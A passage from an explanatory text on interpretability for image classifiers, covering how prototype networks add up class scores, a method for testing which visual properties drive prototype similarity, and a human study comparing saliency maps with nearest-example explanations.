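where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A close match gives a high similarity, which can be well above 1. In a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 for the head of that species and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Each class score is then a simple sum:

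class score = Σ_j (weight of prototype j) × (similarity to prototype j)

Suppose two patches of a cat picture each match their prototype with a similarity of 0.9, but the prototypes have weights of 2 and 0.5. The first patch adds 1.8 points to the cat score and the second adds 0.45. If the display shows only similarity, the patches look the same, although the first contributed four times as much. If it shows weight times similarity, a reader can see the exact contributions, which add up to the cat score because the network adds no constant.

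All of a class's own prototypes have a weight of 1 until the last stage of training adjusts the weights, so equal matches contribute equally before that stage. A prototype also has weights for the other classes, which start at −0.5. If both of our prototypes keep that weight for "dog", the first patch adds 2.25 points to cat's lead over dog and the second adds 0.9, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

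Removing a patch can lower the score by less than the patch contributed, because the network uses only the best match for each prototype. Suppose another part of the picture matches the first prototype with a similarity of 0.8. If we cover the best patch, the network uses the second-best one instead, and the cat score falls by only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points. If the second prototype has no other good match and its similarity falls to 0, covering its patch lowers the score by 0.45 points. Removing the patch with the larger contribution therefore lowers the score less. This is the same redundancy as with the ears and whiskers, although here a developer can look up the other matches.

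### When a match looks wrong to people

It is easy to check the sum but harder to tell what a prototype represents. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) point out in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* that people and networks may judge similarity differently. If a prototype shows a white pelican's head, a person can't tell whether the network is looking for the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. In another example, the network matched a greenish patch from a spotted catbird with a patch of a quite different colour from another species, which a person would probably call a mistake.

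Their answer is to measure what drives the similarity. The software makes five altered copies of a picture, changing the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. It shifts pixels along a wave to distort shapes, for example, and smooths away fine detail to weaken texture. The importance of each property is the loss of similarity at the same position:

importance = (similarity of the original) − (similarity of the altered copy)

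Texture, contrast and shape were important for the catbird, but hue was not. The network had matched the dotted patterns, which makes sense for a spotted bird. To describe a prototype in general, the method averages these losses over the training pictures. It gives more weight to pictures that match the prototype well, because pictures without the prototype would otherwise pull the average towards zero.

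Converting these values into class scores makes them more useful for comparing influence. Suppose a similarity of 3 falls to 2.9 when the hue changes and to 1.8 when the texture becomes smoother. With a prototype weight of 2, the altered patch contributes 0.2 points less in the first case and 2.4 points less in the second. But these differences depend on how much the software changes each property. If it changes the hue slightly and smooths the texture heavily, a developer can't conclude that texture matters twelve times as much. She could vary the strength of each change and check whether texture still has the larger effect.

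### Maps and nearest examples as aids to people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared maps with examples in a large human study. They asked 320 people to decide whether a network had labeled a picture correctly, using either everyday ImageNet classes or 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the picture, the network's label and its confidence. Some saw nothing else, and the others also saw one type of explanation:

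- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for small areas that keep the class score high
- a map from a salient-object detector, which finds the most noticeable object without using the network
- the three training pictures from the predicted class that were most similar to the new picture, according to the network's activations.

Each participant worked with one type throughout, and the results cover 30 pictures per person. The researchers drew these from equal numbers of correctly labeled pictures, wrongly labeled ones and adversarial ones, which contain small changes designed to fool the network. The table gives the average accuracy:

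| What people saw | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people with examples did significantly better than people with Grad-CAM or the object detector. The three types of map didn't differ significantly, even though one of them contained no information about the network being explained. Casper and colleagues used an edge detector to make a similar point without human participants.

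On dog pictures, people who saw examples or Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than those who saw only the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the examples often showed a breed so similar to the correct one that most people couldn't tell them apart. The result depends on the mix of pictures. When the researchers left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in practice, people with examples had the best result for dogs, 82.9%, slightly above the 81.1% for a rule that accepted the network's more confident labels.

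A study of 11 machine-learning researchers found a difference in the same direction as the ImageNet results. The six who used examples were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who used Grad-CAM. This is weak evidence by itself, because even if we treat all 330 answers as independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 8% of such studies.

The study also casts doubt on judging maps by whether they highlight the right object, a test used in the DiffCAM paper and many others. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with people's accuracy on the same pictures. The strongest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The correlations were close to zero for dog pictures and for Extremal Perturbation.

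Examples probably helped because they showed people what the predicted class looks like. If a network labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, three pictures of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph doesn't have. This is good evidence that the label is wrong, but it doesn't show which part of the photograph led to the mistake, or whether the beak mattered more than the wings. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining examples with maps, although maps added little to examples in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues. A better test of whether examples help people compare features would also show how much the class score changes without the beak or without the wings.
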